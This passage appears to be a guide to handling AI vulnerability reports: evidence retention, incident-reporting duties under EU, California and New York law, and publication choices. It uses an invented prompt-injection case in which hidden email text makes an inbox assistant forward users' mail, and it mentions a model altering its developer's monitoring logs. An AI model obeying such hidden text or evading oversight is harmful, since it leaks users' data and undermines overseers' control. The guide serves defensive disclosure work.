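A sensible compromise is to keep the index centrally and the technical accounts only with the people who need them. The index omits the kind of flaw, so the coordinator also needs a short private description of each case to spot duplicates. When two cases look alike, it can ask the holders of the technical accounts for more detail. Several parties can safely keep copies of the event log, which also makes it harder for one party to lose or change an awkward entry. Eight of the 12 reporting systems that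 Longpre and colleagues compared already coordinate to some extent with other organisations, so a reporter should ask which layers a system passes on.

### How long to keep the evidence

Mozilla (2015) publishes its security bugs once they are no longer dangerous, and anyone with an old copy of Firefox can then test them. With a hosted AI model, deleting the transcripts can make the finding impossible to check, but the attack text may stay dangerous for longer.

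It is reasonable to keep the technical account for two years after the case closes, unless the law requires a different period. This gives people time to complain or ask for a review without leaving a working attack on several computers indefinitely. The limit should not depend on a complete fix, because many AI flaws never get one. If the email assistant's case closed on 30 June 2026, the researcher would delete the hidden text and the transcripts on 30 June 2028. She would keep the settings, the counts and a general description of the method. Before then, she could ask a coordinator to recount the 14 successes and sign a short statement of what it found. Later readers would have to trust that statement, but it would be better evidence than her word alone.

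Cases involving personal data cannot wait two years. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) reports that ChatGPT exposed other users' personal and health information. Such reports are hard to judge because a model can invent a convincing patient record. By Uzonyi's account, his submissions were reopened before OpenAI's programme validated them and paid $2,000. OpenAI's 2024 bounty terms tell reporters to delete all copies of other people's data once they have reported it. A reporter who does so has no copy to show if a reviewer then decides that the model made the record up.

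The reporter should still delete the patient's data, because the patient never agreed to its use as evidence. To make up for some of the lost evidence, she can keep the session identifier, the time and a list of the kinds of data that appeared, such as "name, date of birth, diagnosis". She should ask the vendor to preserve the conversation in its own logs until the case closes, and to confirm in writing whether the record belonged to a real person. This leaves the vendor in control of the evidence against it, so she should record in the event log any written refusal to preserve the conversation.

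When the researcher deletes the file, she also has to ask everyone on her list of recipients to delete their copies. If she encrypted the file, destroying the key makes any forgotten backups unreadable. She then records in a final log entry what she deleted, when, and under which rule, so that nobody mistakes a planned deletion for an attempt to hide something.

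## Meeting legal duties to report and keep records

The parties choose the access rules and deletion dates described so far, but the law can override them. A vendor that learns of a death or an attack may have to report it to an authority within days, and may have to keep records it had planned to delete.

A private report of a flaw rarely triggers these duties. None of the laws covered here requires a vendor to notify an authority merely because a researcher has found that its assistant follows hidden instructions. The duty usually begins when the flaw harms someone or an attacker exploits it.

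### When a flaw becomes a reportable incident

The flaw still appeared in 2 of 50 runs with Example Mail's filter on. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 the company finds reliable evidence that a stranger got past the filter and made the assistant forward a law firm's contracts.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, would probably cover the company's phone app and the servers behind it, though it generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website. Under Article 14 of the act, as adopted in 2024, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product once it learns that a malicious actor is exploiting it. Example Mail would have to send an early warning within 24 hours, by 9 a.m. on 2 March, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on 4 March. It would then have to send a final report within 14 days of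 a fix or mitigation becoming available. The researcher's tests a year earlier did not trigger these deadlines, because the act's explanatory recitals exclude vulnerabilities that people find through good-faith testing. If the contracts contained personal data, EU data protection law would probably require a separate notice to another authority, also within 72 hours.

The reporting duty is harder to determine for the health chatbot that doubles doses in Portuguese. A patient's death would seem to be a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, whose definition includes deaths and serious harm to health. But if the chatbot counts as a medical device, Article 73(10) limits the AI Act report to breaches of fundamental rights, because medical devices have their own reporting rules. The vendor's lawyers therefore have to classify the product before they know which reporting rules apply.

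In California the same death would probably not be reportable under SB 53, the state's law on the most powerful AI models. The law's full text, *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A wrong dose would not qualify however many patients took it, because the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

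SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds. Three require actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. Suppose a tester reports that a model altered the logs its developer uses to monitor it. Her report describes a flaw if she built the test to see whether the model would do this, but the developer may have an incident to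 report if it happened while she was using the model for ordinary programming. Her description of the settings and instructions she used could therefore determine whether the developer has to report it.

The company that receives a report may also not be the one with the legal duty. Example Mail buys its model from another company, and SB 53 applies only to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a customer tells Example Mail about a possible critical safety incident, the supplier cannot report it until someone tells them. Their contract should therefore require Example Mail to forward such reports within a day.

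### Who must report, and how quickly

The table covers the main duties. Its AI Act entries follow the text as amended in July 2026, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The other entries follow the 2024 text of the Cyber Resilience Act and the 2025 text of the Code of Practice.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Time limit | How long to keep records | Who may read the report |
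|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No period in Article 55 | The authorities, under the confidentiality rules of Article 78 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed its safety chapter, to the same bodies | Serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | At least 5 years for incident records | As above |
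| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or the AI Office | Serious incident with a proven or reasonably likely link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No period in Article 73 | As above |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers, to a national security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later | No period in Article 14 | Those bodies and other national response teams; the manufacturer also informs affected users |
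| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No period for incident reports; 5 years for text redacted from published documents | The office, and officials to whom it or the Attorney General sends the report |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the state office that administers the act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | As in California | The office, and other government bodies to which it sends the report |

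In both states, the 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police, so it may not reach the office that handles ordinary reports.

Most of these time limits run from the day the company learned of the harm or attack, and none runs from the day a researcher sent in her finding. The event log therefore needs another date, "aware", for the day anyone at the company first received information about the harm or attack. If an injured user writes to customer support on Friday and the security team reads the message on Tuesday, a regulator may well count from Friday.

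New York's rule leaves developers less room to delay than California's. According to New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore cannot gain time by putting off its determination. In California, the 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, a word that SB 53 does not define.

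If a frontier developer had enough information at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, it would have until 9 a.m. on 4 March to report in New York and until 16 March in California. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) states that New York's duties add to those under other laws, so a report to one state does not satisfy the other. The simplest approach is to send both states the same initial report by the earlier deadline and correct it later, since both accept amended reports.

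Either state may eventually let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead. In New York, a developer that did so would still have to send the state a copy of each report when it reported to federal authorities. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so the state's office might not receive the report.

### The European rules in more detail

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk". They must document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. A researcher's report of a jailbreak could reasonably go into the same records, even though the developer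 does not have to send it to the AI Office.

Article 55 contains no deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the European Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. They commit to submit an initial report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports should include the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and the company's response, most of which a vendor with a good event log will already have recorded.

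Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety part of certain products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendments postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the listed uses, to December 2027, and by 12 months for products, to August 2028. The amendments did not suspend duties already in force, so the Article 55 rules still apply.

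The amendments also changed who receives some reports. If the same company, or companies under common ownership, developed both the model and the high-risk system built on it, the report generally goes to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The same applies to AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The official text from the Council of the EU (2026) contains exceptions, including for certain regulated products, law enforcement and the administration of justice. A vendor should work out which authority is responsible for each product before an incident occurs, because a two-day deadline leaves too little time to work through the exceptions.

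Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate after a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters particularly for hosted models, because a vendor's instinct would be to change the model at once, which could destroy the evidence. The rule refers to investigations, and it is unclear whether it covers emergency repairs. A careful vendor would save the exact model version, settings and logs, send an initial report, and then install a filter. Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report, so this need not take long.

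A high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, according to the Council of the EU's text. The vendor therefore doesn't have to prove the system's security twice, but the two acts' reporting duties remain separate.

The Cyber Resilience Act, unlike the AI Act, explicitly allows for an embargo. A national response team that receives a notification normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. It may delay this for justified security reasons, for instance if the vulnerability is still going through coordinated disclosure. A manufacturer that wants a delay should say so in the notification and include the embargo date.

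### California and New York

New York's legislators replaced the original RAISE Act before it took effect (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), so summaries from 2025 may describe rules that no longer exist. Much of the new wording matches SB 53, including the instructions for the reporting form. The form must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

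That is much less than a case file contains. An incident report does not have to give a model version, a rate of occurrence or a method for reproducing the behaviour. It should therefore include the case number, so that investigators can ask for the rest.

Members of the public may use the same reporting channels. A researcher who believes that a developer has ignored a critical safety incident can write to the office herself, although both states' offices must review developers' reports and only "may" review hers. If she has signed a non-disclosure agreement, she should get legal advice first. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents from disclosing a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but a participant in a bounty programme is usually not an employee.

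SB 53 also creates a small record-keeping duty toward those employees. Large developers, which are frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, must let them raise concerns anonymously and then send the employee who raised a concern monthly updates on the company's investigation and response. Outside reporters have no comparable right.

The penalties are modest. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. In New York the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these penalties do not apply to them. The RAISE Act also does not give injured people a new right to sue over a violation.

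Under the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident. If it adds any, a vendor that has kept only what the current form requires might have to reconstruct the missing information from memory.

### How long the law requires records to last

The previous section suggested deleting the technical account two years after a case closes, unless the law requires a different period. None of the rules in the table requires a different period for researchers, but two years may be too short for vendors.

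The clearest rule for incidents is in the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. If a signatory's model caused a serious incident on 10 March 2027 and the company wrote its last analysis on 20 May, the company would have to keep the incident report until at least 10 March 2032 and the analysis until at least 20 May 2032. A single deletion date for the whole file, based on the latest document, is easier to manage.

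The AI Act's ten-year retention period applies to a model's technical documentation, which describes the model in general and will not normally contain one researcher's transcripts. Under Article 54, a general-purpose model developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps this documentation for ten years after the model's release in the EU. Developers of freely available open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

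The AI Office can also stop a planned deletion. Under the new Article 75a, it may order an operator under its supervision to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. If such an order arrives in May 2028, a transcript due for deletion in June must be kept. The person who runs the deletion schedule needs to know about the order, and could easily miss it if the letter goes only to the legal department. The event log should record the order's date and scope.

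Under Article 78, authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it once they no longer need it. This limits what a thief could take from them. It also means that a vendor cannot treat the authority's copy as a backup, and that a researcher checking an old case may find that the authority no longer has the evidence.

### Gold Eagle and the 2015 information-sharing law

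Besides following the mandatory rules above, companies in the United States can voluntarily share software vulnerabilities through Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for bugs found with the help of AI. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) gives the launch date as 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure.

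The clearinghouse is meant to handle the large number of reports that AI tools produce. The executive order, quoted in McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*, gives it three tasks: coordinating scans so that organisations do not duplicate work, finding and validating vulnerabilities, and prioritising repairs and the distribution of patches. At launch, the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but did not say how many it had received or how many of them vendors had fixed.

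Gold Eagle works alongside the existing channels. In a September 2026 analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Wiley explains that Gold Eagle passes vulnerabilities to vendors through CERT/CC's VINCE platform. CISA tells people to keep submitting traditional vulnerability reports directly to VINCE, and a company under attack must still use the ordinary incident channels. The researcher's finding about the email assistant therefore belongs in VINCE, because she found it herself and it concerns a model's behaviour. A memory error that an AI tool finds in the assistant's code would suit Gold Eagle better. Nothing in the order's wording about "software vulnerabilities" and "patches" suggests that its drafters had jailbreaks in mind.

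Participants' main concern is who will read what they submit. American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* notes that the Treasury has promised banks that their scan results will stay private and away from regulators, while Gold Eagle is supposed to share findings across government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, told the newspaper that the biggest risk is sharing sensitive vulnerabilities "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to that data". Before submitting anything, a company should ask in writing which agencies will receive the report, whether they may use it for enforcement, and when they will delete it. It should keep the answers in the case file.

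The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also known as CISA, may offer some protection. It protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats and defences with the government or one another. Its protections also cover confidentiality, antitrust claims and some uses of the information by regulators.

This protection has been unreliable. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress then extended it through September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. Wiley's lawyers wrote in early September that a long-term renewal had widespread support, but they advised companies to prepare for another lapse. Unless Congress extended it again, the act does not protect information shared after 30 September 2026. A company should confirm that an extension is in force on the day it shares a finding, rather than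 rely on older guidance that treats the act as current.

The date of sharing also matters because, under the act's expiry clause, the protections continue for information that a company shared while the act was in force. If someone sues over a report sent on 28 September 2026, the company could use the log to show that it sent the report in time. For later reports, a company may be able to get similar promises in the terms of participation. Wiley's lawyers suggest checking those terms, or government policies on Gold Eagle, if the act has expired or does not clearly cover the activity.

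Even if renewed, the act might not cover every AI flaw. Congress wrote it for threats to computer security, so, like the CVE definition, it would probably leave out the chatbot's dosing error.

### Two ways of keeping secrets from the public

Lawmakers have handled the secrecy of AI safety records in two ways. Incident reports go to an authority in full or in part, and the public sees very little of them. In California and New York, the public sees redacted versions of certain published documents, and the developer has to explain what is missing.

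#### Full reports to the authority

California exempts incident reports from its Public Records Act, which normally lets people request government documents. The exemption also covers employees' reports and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The legislature justified it by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York has a similar exemption for incident reports and risk assessments, and it still applies when the office sends a report to another government body.

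In the EU, Article 78 protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security, but leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. If the AI Office takes a formal decision against a company under its new powers, it must publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty. The public may therefore never hear about an incident that the authority examined and dropped.

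This approach helps a developer that has two days to report and no time to consider how each sentence might help an attacker. The developer can include the attack text and admit what it does not yet know, without worrying that a newspaper will request the document the next day.

The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the authority. If a developer reports an incident late and the office does nothing, others may not have enough information to complain. The states' annual reports will help only a little. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's a year later. Both must contain anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. An office that reviewed 40 incidents could usefully publish the typical delay between discovery and reporting, but if it reviewed only two,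 almost any detail might identify the developer, so a properly anonymised report would contain little information.

#### Redactions with reasons

The other approach applies to the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers must publish in California and, from January, in New York. A framework describes how a large developer manages catastrophic risks, and a transparency report accompanies a new model. Under SB 53, a developer may remove material if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. It must then describe the character of what it removed, justify the removal, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same rule.

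Suppose a transparency report mentions an outside test of an email agent. "Redacted for security reasons" gives a reason but hardly describes what is missing. A better note would be "Removed: 140 words containing the text of an attack. Reason: cybersecurity; the attack still works on some products." Readers can then tell that the missing text is an attack and not, for example, a disappointing test score. The report can still include the result that the attack worked in 14 of 50 runs, because this does not help anyone repeat the attack.

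This lets outsiders object that 140 words is too much, or ask a year later whether the attack still works. An investigator or court can also compare the retained text with the explanation.

SB 53's redaction rule has weaknesses. Developers must describe and justify a redaction only as far as the underlying concern permits, so a company could argue that even the explanation is too dangerous to publish. The law does not provide for routine checks of redactions or give the public a right to the full text, even after the danger has passed. It is also unclear when the five-year retention period begins. A cautious developer would count from the day it published the document, and start again if it later published a revised version with the same redaction.

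The rule covers only documents that developers publish to comply with these laws, and does not require a vendor to publish anything about an individual flaw. The Atlantic Council similarly complains that cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws they can fix without customer action. A hosted AI model is similar in this respect.

A case file can combine the two approaches. The authority could receive the technical account in confidence, and the parties, if they choose to publish the event log, could note in it what they removed and why. Confidentiality makes the most sense for attack text and personal data, since a description of either is usually enough for the public. Withholding the date a vendor learned of an injury is harder to justify.

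Neither approach gives the reporter a right to read what the vendor told the authority about her finding. If Example Mail's supplier reports that an attack was "previously unknown", she may never learn that this contradicts her email of 4 March 2026. She can send the authority her own dated copy of the event log, with the case number, so that an official can check it against the supplier's report.

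## Choosing what to publish, and when

The law rarely requires a vendor to tell the public about an individual flaw, so the parties usually decide for themselves what to publish. Their options range from publishing nothing to publishing the whole case file. The table gives five levels, using the email assistant as an example.

| Level | What would appear | What the public can check | What an attacker learns |
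|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No entry | Nothing | Nothing |
| Count | "Reports received this year: 37. Open for more than 90 days: 5" | Whether the totals change from year to year | That the vendor has open flaws, like almost every vendor |
| Notice | Vendor, product, date of the report, deadline | How long each report has been open | Roughly where to look |
| Summary after mitigation | What the flaw allowed, the test counts, the dates, each party's status | Whether the vendor acted quickly and how well the change worked, if the counts are honest | The kind of attack, and that it may still work |
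| Full report | The attack text, transcripts and settings | The test itself, while the tested version still exists | A working method |

Publishing nothing is reasonable for a few days while the vendor confirms the report. Publishing nothing for longer results in the kind of silent fix that CISA objects to.

A count suits findings so sensitive that even a one-line description would be dangerous, but outsiders can't verify the count. Suppose Example Mail announced on 10 June that no report had been open for more than 90 days. The researcher, whose report of 4 March was still open, would know this was false, but no other outsider would. A vendor can also reduce the number of open reports by declining them, so it should count fixed, mitigated and declined reports separately.

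The full report on some AI flaws should be published almost immediately. An attacker gains little from learning that a health chatbot doubles a dose in Portuguese, while patients and pharmacists need to know which medicine and which question produce the error. The vendor should get a few days to correct the error, but more people may take the wrong dose during a long embargo.

Publishing a working attack is harder to justify. Google Project Zero (2019) defends releasing the details of unfixed software bugs partly because each report usually covers only one of the several bugs an attacker must combine. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another bug. This defence does not apply well to the email assistant, because the hidden text is the whole attack and anyone can paste it into a message.

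### Announcing a report before the fix

On 29 July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes a notice about a week after reporting a bug, giving the vendor, product, report date and deadline. Until the deadline, it withholds technical details, exploit code and anything else it believes "would materially assist discovery" (Willis, 2025).

The notices are meant for companies that depend on someone else's fix. A chip maker may repair a driver months before a phone maker includes the repair in an update, and phone owners remain exposed until then. Willis calls this delay the upstream patch gap. A phone maker that sees a notice can ask the chip maker about it. Project Zero normally refuses to send its reports to affected third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. The notice may therefore be the only warning these companies get.

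AI products can benefit in the same way. If a notice were published about the model behind Example Legal's assistant, the company would know to ask its supplier what was wrong. Vendors whose products nobody builds on benefit less. Willis accepts that a notice may bring them only unwelcome attention, but says that they account for a minority of the bugs Project Zero reports.

The results so far are modest. By 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page listed 107 bugs reported that year. Vendors had fixed 57, another 44 were open but within their deadlines, and six were overdue. The median repair took 42 days, but this makes vendors look faster than they were, because it leaves out every bug still waiting for a fix. A fairer comparison uses only bugs that Project Zero had reported at least 90 days earlier:

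| | Reported June to December 2025 | Reported in 2026, at least 90 days before 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 38 | 46 |
| Fixed within 90 days | 25 (66%) | 37 (80%) |
| Median time to fix, with overdue bugs counted as slowest | 76.5 days | 70.5 days |

(The 2025 column leaves out one bug that Project Zero closed without a fix.)

The improvement from 66% to 80% is weak evidence of the notices' effect, since vendors worked under them in both periods. The mix of software also changed, and in 2026 it included FreeType, a small font library whose maintainers fixed four bugs in four days or less. Between February 2015 and July 2025, almost entirely before the trial, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 bugs (85%) within 90 days, according to Google Project Zero. There is no evidence in these figures that the notices made vendors faster.

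They also don't show whether the patch gap has shrunk. The 2026 table has a column for the first known date a user's device received the fix, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 fixed bugs and the same day as the fix for the other 11. Project Zero's 2025 table contains one informative case, a Samsung bug that was fixed on 7 October and whose fix reached the first known phone three weeks later.

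The notices have been more useful for holding vendors to account. Five of the six overdue bugs in the 2026 table were in Google's Pixel phones and Android software, and two of those had been open for 231 days. Readers can therefore check whether Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, exposes only competitors' delays. In the 2025 table, one Pixel bug has a listed repair time of 98 days, although its two dates are 90 days apart. The error makes a repair that met the deadline look late, and readers can catch it only because Project Zero publishes both dates.

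It is unclear whether the notices will continue under the November 2026 rules. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) does not mention them. Project Zero still described them as a trial ten days before the change.

### Whether a notice helps attackers

Even a product's name can help someone find a flaw, so critics can reasonably call an early notice a small disclosure. Google Project Zero accepts that any level of detail may have consequences, but argues that an attacker gains nothing useful from hearing that somebody has reported a vulnerability in, say, Android's media server, because all complex software contains vulnerabilities.

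The reply is convincing for a single notice about a large product such as Windows, which contains an enormous amount of code. But other notices name openh264 or libhevc, which are single video libraries, so the same rule reveals much more about some bugs than others.

A list also reveals more than its separate entries. Of the 44 open bugs on 3 November, 25 had the label "Apple, Image Codecs". An attacker could conclude that the code Apple's devices use to read images was a good place to search. This matters more now than when Project Zero wrote its reply, because AI tools have made searching easier. The team now finds several bugs a week in targets where it once found a few a year. Attackers with similar tools may search that code anyway, and the tables do not record whether any of them found a bug after reading a notice.

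The same caution applies to AI systems. A notice can safely name a general-purpose model, but Example Mail should leave out the name of its inbox assistant or publish its notices in quarterly batches.

### Google's automatic publication of rewarded reports

Google will soon publish some full reports without waiting for a request. Its *Expanding Transparency* sets out the rule for its main bug bounty, the Google & Alphabet Vulnerability Reward Program. If a report is submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earns at least $10,000, Google will publish it on its bug-hunting website. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after paying the reward and notifying the researcher.

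Suppose a researcher reports a bug on 7 December, Google fixes it on 11 January 2027, and the reward follows on 8 February. The wait after the fix ends on 10 February and the wait after the reward ends on 15 February, so Google could publish from 15 February.

Reporters may remain anonymous, since many do not want their names published next to a sum of money. They may also propose edits, such as removing account identifiers, and Google makes its own privacy edits. The announcement does not mention a way to refuse publication altogether.

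The rule leaves out anything that earns less than $10,000, as well as reports from special events or grants that may involve unreleased products. Rewards depend partly on how well the reporter writes. In an older version of the programme's reward table, Google lists $13,337 for a flaw that exposes a user's saved address in an ordinary Google application. A low-quality report of the same flaw earns half, or about $6,670, and would stay private. For some low-priority applications, the standard maximum is $5,000, even for a flaw that lets an attacker take control of the server.

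The new publication rule probably doesn't cover reports about AI, because it names only the Google & Alphabet programme. Google moved AI reports into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. If Google extended the rule, some AI flaws would earn enough to qualify. SecurityWeek reported rewards of up to $15,000 for extracting sensitive data from flagship and standard AI products, which is roughly what the email assistant's flaw allows.

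Researchers can still publish AI findings themselves. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* asks for reasonable notice and time to fix the problem, but says "we buy bugs, not silence". Google also comments on drafts that reporters choose to share. This policy is much more permissive than those of the biology bounties, although reporters who publish on their own have to do the editing that Google would otherwise help with.

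### When a flaw becomes rarer but never disappears

Google's 30-day period and Anthropic's wait before publishing full details of the software bugs it finds both start when a bug is fixed. If a flaw is only made rarer, these periods may never start. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe a similar problem with features that people can misuse. Google often cannot remove such a risk without disabling the feature, so it adds protections that make large-scale misuse harder.

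Project Zero avoids the problem because its publication dates no longer depend on a fix. It made this change partly because vendors have started to protect users in ways other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program, which makes "fixed" harder to define. Adding a filter to a model makes "fixed" harder to define in the same way.

Adopting this rule in full would release attacks that still work. After Example Mail's change, the hidden text succeeded in 2 of 50 runs. If that rate held for other users, an attacker who copied the text and sent it to 10,000 of them would get mail from about 400. Given the small number of runs, the true figure could be from about 100 to 1,300.

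The summary and the attack text therefore need separate publication dates. The parties could agree to publish the summary two weeks after the retest or 120 days after the report, whichever comes first. The email assistant was retested on 17 June, so the summary would be due on 1 July, one day before the 120-day limit. The length of that limit is a matter of judgement, but it should apply whether or not the vendor says the flaw is fixed.

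They could then review the attack text every six months. The researcher can publish it once it has failed on the current version in enough runs to be convincing and the other affected vendors have had time to act. If the text has already spread publicly, withholding it achieves little, and defenders may need a copy to test their filters. The last review should come before June 2028, when the researcher is due to delete the text. If the attack still works then, she deletes the text without publishing it.

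A summary also needs updating when the danger changes. If someone gets past Example Mail's filter and steals a law firm's contracts, as in the March 2027 example, the company should add the theft to the public record as soon as it has protected its users. A firm that had read "reduced, still present" the previous July, rather than "fixed", would have had a reason to switch off forwarding in time.

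When a vendor refuses to act on a software bug, Google Project Zero publishes the technical details and its own assessment of the vendor's answer. It reasons that if the vendor does not treat the bug as a security problem, nobody needs to keep it secret. This puts useful pressure on vendors to take reports seriously. Publishing a working prompt, however, endangers users who had no part in the vendor's decision. The researcher can publish the refusal and a summary immediately, but should release the prompt only if users have some way to protect themselves.

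### Testing a summary before it comes out

Project Zero judges each detail in its notices by whether it would materially help someone discover the bug. This is a good starting point, but the people making that judgement already know what the bug is, so they are poorly placed to guess how much a hint would reveal to others.

The researcher can test whether a draft summary reveals too much by asking two colleagues who have not seen the case to look for the flaw, using their own test accounts. One gets only what is already public, while the other also gets the draft. Both have one working day and the same tools. If only the colleague with the draft finds the flaw, the draft reveals too much. If both find it, secrecy already offers little protection and the vendor should hurry. If neither does, the result is mildly reassuring, although a determined attacker may spend longer than a day. The colleague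 with the draft should keep it out of public chatbots.

She should also read the draft beside everything else the parties have published. A notice from March might name the assistant, and the vendor's release notes for 15 June might mention "better handling of hidden text". Neither reveals the attack on its own, but a summary that dates the vendor's fix for a mail leak to 15 June would let readers connect them.

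The researcher should next check whether the method works on other products. If it does, a summary that is safe for Example Mail's customers may still endanger Example Legal's, and the researcher should wait to publish it until Example Legal has been warned.

A summary can also leave out too much. It should tell customers enough to decide whether to keep using the feature, and outsiders enough to judge how quickly the vendor acted. If readers would feel misled were the whole case file to leak a year later, the summary needs more detail. For example, calling the email flaw "resolved" would mislead them, because the attack still succeeded twice in the retest.

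### The same finding in private and in public

The email assistant's entry in the private technical account might look like this. The details are made up, including a retest with four wordings that the researcher had held back from the vendor.

> Case 2026-014 concerns the summary feature of the Example Mail inbox assistant, "version 3", on the website with default settings. Example Models supplies the model. On 3 March 2026, between 09:02 and 11:47 UTC, the researcher sent a test account an email with white text below the signature. The text was worded as a notice from the mail administrator and contained a command to forward a message to a second account (full wording in file A, session identifiers in file B). The assistant did so in 14 of 50 runs. On 15 June the vendor added a filter for commands in text the user cannot see. On 17 June the same email worked in 2 of 50 runs. Of the four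 wordings the vendor had not seen, only wording 9, which puts the command in visible text disguised as a footer, worked, in 5 of 50 runs.

The public version, dated 1 July, might read:

> Report 2026-014 concerns the Example Mail inbox assistant. A stranger could send an email that made the assistant forward a user's messages without permission. In tests with invented mail on 3 March 2026, this happened in 14 of 50 runs. The researcher reported it on 4 March, and a member of the security team replied on 6 March. Example Mail rated the flaw medium; the researcher rated it high. On 15 June Example Mail added a filter, and it considers the flaw fixed. On 17 June the same email still worked in 2 of 50 runs, and a reworded one worked in 5 of 50. The researcher considers the flaw reduced but still present. Users with confidential mail can switch off automatic forwarding. This report omits the attack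 text and how it works, because the attack still succeeds; details of the filter, which could help attackers avoid it; the supplier's name, until its other customers have been warned; and account information, for privacy. The next review is on 1 January 2027.

Each removal has its own reason, and some of the missing details can return later.

| Removed | Reason | When it can return |
|---|---|---|
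| Wording of the hidden text | Anyone could copy it | When it no longer works, here or elsewhere |
| White type, position and disguise | A competent attacker could rebuild the email from these | With the wording |
| How the filter works | It shows an attacker what to avoid | When Example Mail replaces the filter |
| Why wording 9 succeeds | It describes a current way past the filter | After a change that stops it |
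| The supplier's name | It points to other products that may have the same flaw | When the supplier's other customers have had time to respond |
| Session identifiers and exact times | They could help someone trace the researcher's accounts, and outsiders cannot look them up | Never |

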